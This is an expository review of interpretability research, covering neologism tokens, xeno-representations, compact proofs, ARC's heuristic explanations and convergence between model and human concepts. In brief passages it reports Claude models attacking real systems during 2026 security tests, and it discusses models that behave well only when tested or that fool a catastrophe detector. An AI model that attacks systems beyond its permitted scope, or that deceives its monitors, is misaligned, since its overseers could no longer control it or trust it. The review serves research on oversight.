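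Many of the other synonyms resemble the word from which the embedding started. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The words for answers full of "like" and for flattery both started as "single". Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the first, and "unique", "distinct" and "individual" for the second. The synonyms may therefore reflect the starting word as well as what training added, although those for the word for long answers ("detailed", "lengthy", "extensive") do fit the training.

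*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found something similar after training soft prompts for a model that handles images and text. When asked directly what the learned tokens meant, the model usually described the token they had started from, a blank space. A more elaborate procedure produced a useful English prompt that scored 12.5 on a test of finding objects in images. But the same procedure without the learned tokens scored 12.2, so nearly all of the benefit came from the procedure. Plug-in evaluation would be more convincing with this kind of comparison, and with random English words tested alongside the synonyms. The published scores give a little evidence about how random words would perform. Asking Gemma for a "record" answer left it at 42.8 sentences, so not every odd noun shortens its answers, but asking for an "accurate" one closed 27% of the gap to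 the short answers.

The blog post acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe such words successfully. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues likewise say in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations* that prompting models to describe their own internal states is unreliable, because the results are sensitive to the settings. They train a small adapter to improve the descriptions without changing the model itself.

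One experiment in the follow-up used a concept that came closer to having no everyday word. The researchers trained a new word for responses that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. But the experiment tested whether the word could control the responses, not whether anyone learned what they had in common.

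### Later tests

The closest thing to an independent replication is Park, Ramamurthi and Terry's *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). They trained two words for another model, Mistral 7B: ~short, for answers of under 50 words, and ~kidmode, for answers suited to schoolchildren. Each word closed much of the gap to its training answers, as the table shows, but ordinary English instructions did about as well for length and better for children's answers. Using both words in one prompt worked poorly for ~kidmode, which is a problem because the method's words are supposed to combine like other words.

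| Prompt | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| The one relevant new word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |
| The English instruction behind the training data | 94.8% | 85.7% |

When asked to describe ~kidmode, the model sometimes invented words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues think these were probably failed attempts to produce ~kidmode, because the word had rarely appeared in the responses the model was trained on. Unlike Hewitt's group, they had allowed the model to generate new words.

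Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained new words on definitions instead of examples of behaviour. One stood for recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Given 215 learner answers with mistakes, Llama 3.1 8B recast 17% when the prompt used the English word "recasting" and 62% when it used the new word. Most of its other corrections under the English word were explicit. This experiment is the clearest case of a new word conveying a human concept better than the existing word does. Putting the full definitions in the prompt raised the recasting rate to 94%, but the model then also "corrected" 90% of the answers that had no mistakes, compared with 54% for the new word.

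The new word for hallucinations (fluent but false answers) had no such advantage. Telling the model not to produce them reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9% when the instruction used the new word and to 19.1% when it used the English one, mainly because the model more often declined to answer.

Sastre and Rosá also trained a word on a 35-page article about an invented landmark in Montevideo, the "Austral Tower". The model sensibly used the word to refer to a famous tower in that city, but it made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. With a similar word for the Eiffel Tower, the model answered accurately. A trained word seems better at selecting what a model already represents than at adding facts. That is some reason to use such words to study machine concepts, which the model already has by definition.

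### Terms the field has already coined

Interpretability researchers already coin new terms. One is "induction head", which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2021 and which is now standard. An induction head is a part of a transformer's attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If "Marie Curie" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie".

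The term "induction head" shows that a new name can be useful, but it gives only limited support to Hewitt and colleagues. It can be defined in one ordinary sentence, so it is the kind of abbreviation that defenders of existing words already accept. Goodₘ has no such definition, only a set of examples and an embedding. "Induction head" and sentimentₘ also refer to things researchers have located inside a network, whereas goodₘ refers to whatever makes a model produce certain responses, wherever that may be.

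### Communication in both directions

Ayonrinde's companion paper, *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025), also treats interpretability as communication. It argues that a good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person who receives it and effectively communicated, and that mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness. It proposes Concept Enrichment, which uses an AI system's representations to teach people new and useful concepts. The two versions are Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. Their names suggest that the first puts the teaching before the explanation and the second involves a dialogue. The description can then rely less on concepts the reader already has, but the reader has to learn enough to follow it.

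*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that people and machines can communicate through named concepts only if each name has the same, or similar enough, meaning for both. The steering experiments show that a model responds to a word as its trainers intended. Researchers would still need to test whether people can learn a machine's word and correctly predict where it applies.

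### Objections

Hewitt and colleagues accept the simplest objection, that naming something is not the same as understanding it. A name may help people discuss a concept before they understand it, but it can also hide how little anyone knows about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of models' descriptions of their own internal states, points out that one could find a speaker in a crowd from a description of only their shirt. Similarly, a description may pick out the right internal state without saying what the state does.

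Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest how people might come to understand a newly named concept. They imagine a chess-playing language model that introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles about it and adjusts its explanations to what the player has understood. The name gives the player a label for what the lessons teach. The example is hypothetical, although researchers have taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero without this kind of dialogue. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model. They think directly inspecting a model's internals may work better for safety checks when the model might deceive people.

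A more serious problem for interpretability is that a word can steer a model without describing its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it reproduces a model's outputs, but they want explanations to meet a stricter standard and match the model at every layer. Neologism embedding learning and plug-in evaluation compare only responses. Many different inputs can produce the same response, and the learned ones may not make sense to a reader. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reviews evidence that the existing words closest to a soft prompt are often uninformative and sometimes contradict the task the prompt was trained for.

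Hewitt and colleagues count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model, and perhaps the model can use it in return. They do not claim to solve the problem of faithfulness. The word ensureₕ meets their standard, but researchers learn little from it about how Gemma controls length. To connect a trained word with a mechanism, they would have to find out what it changes inside the network. Sastre and Rosá suggest using SAEs to identify which features their tokens affect.

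A private vocabulary could also shut outsiders out. Even existing terms don't guarantee agreement. *Explanation for Whom?* observes that a developer and a regulator can carefully read the same chart of what influenced a model's output and still disagree about whether it explains anything. A word like goodₘ is harder for outsiders than ordinary jargon because no dictionary can define it. Its meaning depends on an embedding made for one model, so a critic needs both the model and the embedding to test any claim about the word. The developer may also have to train the word again for the next model.

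Kim and colleagues share the concern about lay people and note that opaque technologies have often deepened social divides. They propose that the model tailor its explanations to each user, then write a report of the conversation for other people to check. Those people could follow the report only if it explained any new words in terms they already know.

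## The case that a finding needs no human meaning

Researchers who coin a word for a machine concept still hope that people will learn what it means, but others think a finding can be useful even if nobody ever does. Some in this second group would report where a structure is and what it does, and leave its meaning open. Others would replace the verbal explanation with a mathematical object that a computer can check or use.

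### Structures without a translation

Suppose a researcher finds a structure in a language model that responds strongly to certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social situations. Strengthening it changes how the model plans and which words it picks, and suppressing it removes those effects. Nobody can say what the inputs have in common. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use a very similar example in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) to argue that the researcher has learned something definite. They call such a structure a xeno-representation, a machine concept for which no adequate human counterpart is available.

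A number, a set of coordinates or a procedure for finding a structure again is enough to identify it, and Pierucci's group thinks that interpreting its meaning can wait. There is a precedent in neuroscience, where, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers learned over several decades to ask separately what a component represents, how a population of neurons organises information and which other neurons receive it.

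Pierucci and colleagues expect researchers to start by locating and measuring xeno-representations, then to translate them partially and, in some cases, understand them fully. Their claim is therefore weaker than the claim that models have alien concepts, which people could never understand.

### A protocol for finding candidates

Most methods start from a human category and look for it in the model, so they are unlikely to turn up anything that people have no category for. Pierucci's group proposes to start from the model instead:

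1. Find a structure, such as a direction or an SAE feature, that recurs across prompts and datasets.
2. Strengthen it, weaken it or replace it, and measure what changes downstream.
3. Describe its geometry, for example which other representations lie near it and whether it persists from layer to layer.
4. Only then try to say what it means. The structure becomes a candidate if the labels are weak or keep changing while its location and effects stay the same.

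The second step needs controls, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model. Suppose that adding the candidate direction raises the number of refusals from 10 in 100 to 40. The effect is specific to the candidate if random directions of the same length raise it only to 12, but if they raise it to 38, the researcher has mostly just disrupted the model. Removing a structure is also difficult, because setting it to zero may put the network in a state it never normally enters, so researchers have to justify whatever value they put in its place.

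Researchers should also look for candidate features in one dataset and test them on another. With 32,000 features and a test with a 5% false-positive rate, about 1,600 would seem to have an effect by chance.

These are sensible standards for any interpretability finding, but the fourth step is weaker evidence than the others. Labels can be unstable because the labelling method is poor, or because the structure mixes two ordinary concepts. Each frequency in the modular addition network would have been a good candidate for a structure with no human meaning until somebody recognised the rotation. A useful check would be to run the same labelling method on structures whose meaning is already known and see how often it fails.

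It is also unclear what counts as an "adequate" human concept. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the reading of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. They suggest that the model's distinction may be more precise than "expectation violation", which roughly covers all four. The feature has a human counterpart if a rough match is adequate, but requiring an exact match may make nearly every machine concept a xeno-representation, including the sentiment neuron.

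Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of a xeno-representation. The examples in their catalogue are hypothetical. The first, the "echoid", would make distant words more likely to share some feature of their spelling, a pattern they admit people could describe completely. They also discuss incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. The researchers treat this as a warning against taking a model's stated reasons at face value, and say it is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

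### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci's group also argues mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a model outnumber the descriptions people could give of them. In this argument, a property is a set of internal states. Three neurons that can each be on or off have 8 possible states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible properties. One of them is "the first neuron is on", which covers four of the 8 states. In general, N states allow 2ᴺ properties.

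If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the number of states is infinite. Cantor's theorem then implies that no list, even an endless one, could include all the properties. An endless list could include every finite description in English, mathematics or computer code, starting with those one symbol long, then those two symbols long, and so on. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

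Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and the argument becomes one about the length of descriptions. Twenty on-off neurons have 1,048,576 states. One can describe any property of these states by writing a 1 or a 0 for each state, which takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes. There are far fewer short descriptions than properties, so fewer than one property in a thousand can have a description that is more than ten bits shorter.

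The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a thermostat. Temperature varies continuously, so most sets of temperatures have no finite description. The thermostat uses only one of them, "below 20 degrees", which everybody understands. Pierucci and colleagues accept the general point, agreeing that most properties are arbitrary divisions of the space of states and that only evidence can show which ones a trained model uses.

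A trained network is also a finite description of whatever it computes. One can specify the property a feature tracks by giving the network's weights, the feature's location and the threshold above which it counts as active. This description may be very long and uninformative to a reader, but it is finite. No actual network could therefore compute the properties that, by Cantor's theorem, have no finite description. The protocol could never find them either, because a procedure for locating a structure is itself a description of it.

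The remaining question is whether a particular network's distinctions have descriptions short and clear enough for people to use. Counting cannot settle this, because training does not pick properties at random. Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that a model may have a state halfway between "love" and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but this does not settle the question either. Any two lists of numbers have an average, and they grant that its existence is not interesting unless the model does something systematic with it.

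### Proofs in place of words

People can rely on a proof that a network performs well without knowing what any part of the network means, as long as they trust the program that checks the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such proofs to measure how well they understood a network.

Gross's group trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations but requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. The group looked for proofs between these extremes and measured each proof's length by the number of operations it required.

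The researchers first worked out the networks' mechanism so that they could shorten the proofs. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so when 50 and 47 both appear, 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47. The networks then copy what they attend to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Knowing some of this structure allows a proof to skip most inputs. For example, it can skip (12, 40, 7, 31) and check only simpler inputs that end in 31 and contain 40 with at most one of the other two numbers. If a network of this type gets all of those right, it also gets (12, 40, 7, 31) right.

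| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst about them | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without an algebraic trick based on the mechanism | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

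The last column shows how many quantities a researcher would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. The shorter proofs generally leave less unexplained but guarantee less. A shorter proof therefore reflects better understanding only when the guarantee is the same, as with two proofs that a network is at least 95% accurate. The researchers also compared proofs of the same kind across networks and found tighter guarantees where their account of the attention pattern fitted the network more closely.

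The guarantees fall because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it does not explain. In one case, the researchers replaced several matrices with simpler versions, each with a small error. They could not explain why the errors would not add up, so they had to assume that the errors combined in the most harmful way possible. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small.

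*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability work, treats compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. This somewhat supports the idea that a finding needs no human meaning, since the test doesn't depend on how the explanation is worded. But Gross's group used the proofs to test an interpretation they already had in ordinary words (attend to the larger numbers, then copy), and reported that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

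### Explanations written for algorithms

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could relax the worst-case standard and aim for guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that supported their project, is attempting this with "heuristic explanations". Its 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* described the aim as explanations that are mathematical instead of written in natural language.

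The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states explicitly that people need not understand an explanation of a neural network. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate some quantity, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

Knowing a model's structure can make the probability of a rare failure easier to estimate. Suppose a model's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples in total, whereas testing the model without knowing it would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

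The Center wants estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means made without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. For example, suppose a network reads 20 binary digits and outputs a number, and a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. A researcher then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Most people would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm would still count every untested input as 0 and answer 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It may answer 1 only if it is given an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. This caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

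Under the Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, this caution need not reduce accuracy. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by N. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets a mechanistic algorithm do at least as well in about the same time. Since an explanation could simply contain the answer, the algorithm must use the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version adds that a program could build the explanation during training, in no more time than the training takes.

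### What the Alignment Research Center has achieved

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods, applies this standard, which differs greatly from the usual one. It measures full understanding by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, the surprise in an explanation and the surprise that remains afterwards. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, and finding that two quantities agree to within one part in 2,048 adds 11. Researchers count a network as fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find it.

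One network with 10 weights picks the smaller of two numbers, making about one mistake in 13,000. The researchers explained its accuracy with 18 simple comparisons and two near-equalities, totaling 40 bits, and consider it fully understood. They think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights as well. They do not understand one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time.

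The researchers worked out roughly what five of the larger network's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number up to a certain point. They used what they learned to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. Many interpretability researchers would report this as a finding. The Alignment Research Center calls the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good enough estimate of the network's accuracy. By this standard, a list of sign checks that few people would care to read can succeed where a clear description in familiar concepts falls short.

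The main success so far concerns larger networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. The idea is easiest to see with one neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging its outputs on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

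For a whole network, the method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes a summary of each layer's activations from the summary of the previous layer. The summary includes average activations and how pairs of neurons vary together. More detailed versions add similar statistics for groups of three or four neurons. For a layer of 256 neurons, the statistics for groups of three form a table of 16.8 million numbers, many of them duplicates, and nobody tries to say what the entries mean.

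For the same amount of computation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 on networks with four layers. On networks with eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event.

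This is progress on estimation, but it is little evidence on whether learned concepts need a human interpretation, because a network with random weights has learned nothing and so has no concepts to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge. They did train a network with their method, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights stop being random.

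*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal overview of the Alignment Research Center's work, says that the group has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The group also does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding learned structure and turning it into an explanation that an algorithm can use. The overview says that continued failure on this would be "a huge red flag". Meanwhile, the center has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

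Researchers also disagree about whether such work is interpretability. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *AlgZoo* describes the Center's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The approach does not meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires terms that a person can understand, but this matters little to someone who only wants to know how often a model will fail.

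### Describing the recipe instead of the result

A finding can also describe how a network came about, without naming what the network represents. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can specify a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. They suggest that people can understand the architecture, the objective and the learning rule far more easily than the trained solution, and that the same may be true of brains.

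Their suggestion gives readers a short explanation in terms they can follow, without requiring a meaning for any feature. It also explains things that a list of features does not, such as why a network learned those features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as an opportunity for mechanistic interpretability, which has mostly described the mechanisms networks learn and paid less attention to how and why they form.

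But an auditor cannot learn from the recipe what one particular network does. The same code can produce a lending model that discriminates by age or one that doesn't, depending on the data. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that an interpretation of an architecture doesn't explain what the trained weights encode if it fits every possible setting of the weights. The paper's method starts from a network whose weights carry out a known algorithm and limits how far training can move them. This roughly preserves the original interpretation, but it doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way.

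Adding the data and random numbers used in training would complete the recipe, but it would still be hard to use. The Center's overview gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully determines the system. But getting an answer from that program requires repeating the training. The overview speculates that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

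### Deciding whether an unexplained structure matters

All these proposals face the objection that somebody still has to decide whether an unexplained structure is important. Pierucci and colleagues allow researchers to measure outcomes with no obvious significance, such as a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". A researcher could establish that effect beyond doubt and still not know whether it is a harmless quirk or a signal from one copy of a model to another.

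Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring only outcomes they already care about, such as refusals. But they will then miss any structure that affects only other outcomes, which is the kind Pierucci's group wants to find. The group's main criticism of current safety tests is that they cover only dangers people have already thought to specify.

A defender can reply that it is often reasonable to act before understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could do this because they knew what pain was and could tell when it stopped, but they had to discover many of aspirin's side effects by experience. Similarly, if researchers have measured a feature's effects on 10,000 prompts but have no idea what it represents, they have little basis for predicting where else it will matter.

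Formal explanations account better for untested inputs, because a compact proof covers every input and a heuristic explanation would cover a whole distribution. But people still have to choose the quantity to prove or estimate. This was easy for Gross's networks, because the correct output was the largest number in the input. For a general-purpose model, the Alignment Research Center proposes a "catastrophe detector", such as a group of language models that checks whether an output is suspicious, but concedes that a smarter model could fool it. According to the 2026 overview, the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

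The division of labour works best for harms that people can define without looking inside the model, such as an attack on a power grid. It works less well for deception, which depends partly on what the model believes and is trying to do. To define deception, someone may have to interpret the structures that the formal approach would leave uninterpreted. The Center hopes to avoid this problem with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good but come from an unusual mechanism, without interpreting the mechanism. The overview's writer cannot "even begin to articulate" how this detection would work, and the idea is mostly on hold.

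## Whether models form the same concepts as people

The more concepts models share with people, the more of a model's concepts existing words can describe. There are good reasons to expect a lot of overlap. Measurements so far support this for broad categories, but much less for finer distinctions.

### Why good predictors might share concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are useful for predicting the world. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing and keeps those that affect other things. To predict what a gear will do to the rest of a machine, one needs to know its angle, but not where its atoms are. A person and a neural network that both had to predict the machine would therefore have reason to track the angle. The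 hypothesis allows for minds with different experiences to have different concepts. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they soon form one once they see it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

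- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. One can work it out from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and someone who knows it can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion from the motion of those in a distant one.

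If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, anyone who knows Bob's latent can calculate Alice's. This is because Alice's latent can be recovered from X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use all the details of X₁ as his latent, or all the details of X₂, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

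The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

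This guarantee is much narrower than the hypothesis. Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A model that predicts something better than people do breaks that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover cases like AlphaGo's 37th move, which are the main reason for wanting new words. The theorem also shows only that the information is somewhere in Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to which latents.

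Another reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that they learn by predicting text that people wrote. A model that keeps track of which character is jealous will predict the rest of a novel better than one that doesn't. But text also contains regularities that its writers never noticed, such as small differences in how often particular authors use "upon", and tracking those improves a model's predictions too.

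### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks' representations are converging, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, so an image model and a language model may both end up representing that scene. Huh and colleagues conjecture that as models improve, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, which the paper compares to Plato's ideal forms. One reason they give is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on many tasks have less room to differ.

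Researchers cannot compare the activations of an image model and a language model number by number, because the lists differ in length and order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items have similar activations in each model, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For a photograph of a lighthouse, for example, they would find the ten images closest to it in the image model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those images, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The average over all pairs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for chance.

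Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models, although the similarity was low. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) later used the same images and measured a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, meaning that on average the two shared between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

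### How much of the convergence survives

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. They examined nearest-neighbour scores, which are local because they depend only on which items are close together, and global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which depend on the whole arrangement of items. CKA roughly measures how closely the similarities between pairs of items in one model match those in the other.

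Larger models can get higher similarity scores without having more similar representations. Their activation vectors are longer, which raises CKA even between unrelated representations when the number of items stays the same. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a high score by luck.

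To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and each time redid the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. If that threshold is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a weaker version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, not a refutation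 of it.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute that the agreement is only local. They joined all 1,024 items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two models shared. This measure also rose with ability after the correction, though the trend weakened when they also required the shared links to have similar lengths. But the measure is still partly local, because the shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half of the total. That may be why it correlates so strongly with the nearest-neighbour score (0.97).

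A more serious problem, raised by Koepke and colleagues, is that even the "local" agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1%. When the search covered 15 million images, the ten nearest were far more similar to the original, and the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data remained stable as the collection grew. The score seems to have fallen because, with more images to choose from, each model finds close matches of a different kind. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may pick out another car in the same pose, and a language model the same make of car in any pose. Agreement remained stable if the neighbourhood always included the closest 1%. The models therefore seem to agree that the picture shows a car, but not on which other cars it most resembles.

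Koepke's group also reported that newer language models no longer followed the trend that better models agree more with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that this result depends on the captions. For 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the difference probably came from the captions' quality rather than their length.

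With good captions, the agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024 images, so their reply addresses the trend and not the finer distinctions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such rankings. It reports that when each item had a single caption, a language model with only 22 million parameters agreed with vision models better than every model with 7 billion did. After a correction for what single captions leave out, the small model fell behind one family of larger models on a set of videos.

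### Why agreement between models is not agreement with people

All these scores compare one model with another. People wrote many of the captions, but nobody asked them which images they found similar. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues mention the brain only briefly, and proposes to test the hypothesis on brain recordings. If brains share the same representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match the recordings better.

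Different models can also rely on similar patterns that people cannot perceive. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered photographs so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make an image classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They gave each photograph the mistaken label and trained a new network only on these relabeled photographs. To a person, about nine in ten of the labels were wrong. Yet the new network correctly classified 63% of unaltered photographs in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. The alterations must have contained patterns that correlate with categories such as cats, and that networks can use although people can't see them. Ilyas's group called these non-robust features and found that networks with different architectures relied on similar ones.

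Later work limited this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran showed the same year that some alterations fool a network but are useless for training a new one, so some of these mistakes are simply errors rather than responses to predictive patterns. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. These features may therefore reflect one way of training image classifiers more than neural networks in general. They still show that a pattern can be predictive, and common to several models, without being a human concept.

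### Comparing language models' categories with human ones

In a more direct test, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' groupings of words with people's own categories. The 1,049 items, in 34 categories such as furniture and birds, come from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For each of more than 40 models, an algorithm sorted the embeddings of these words into as many groups as people use. The overlap between these groups and the human categories is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means identical groups.

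Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate current language models and learn from which words appear near each other, scored nearly as high as the language models. This fits the idea that broad human categories are easy to learn from human text, even for models that aren't especially capable.

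Agreement within categories was much weaker. People regard an orange as a very typical fruit and a squash as a poor example. For most models, these typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity between the item's embedding and the category's embedding. If features behave in the same way, the label "fruit" may correctly describe what a feature covers but mislead readers about what activates it most.

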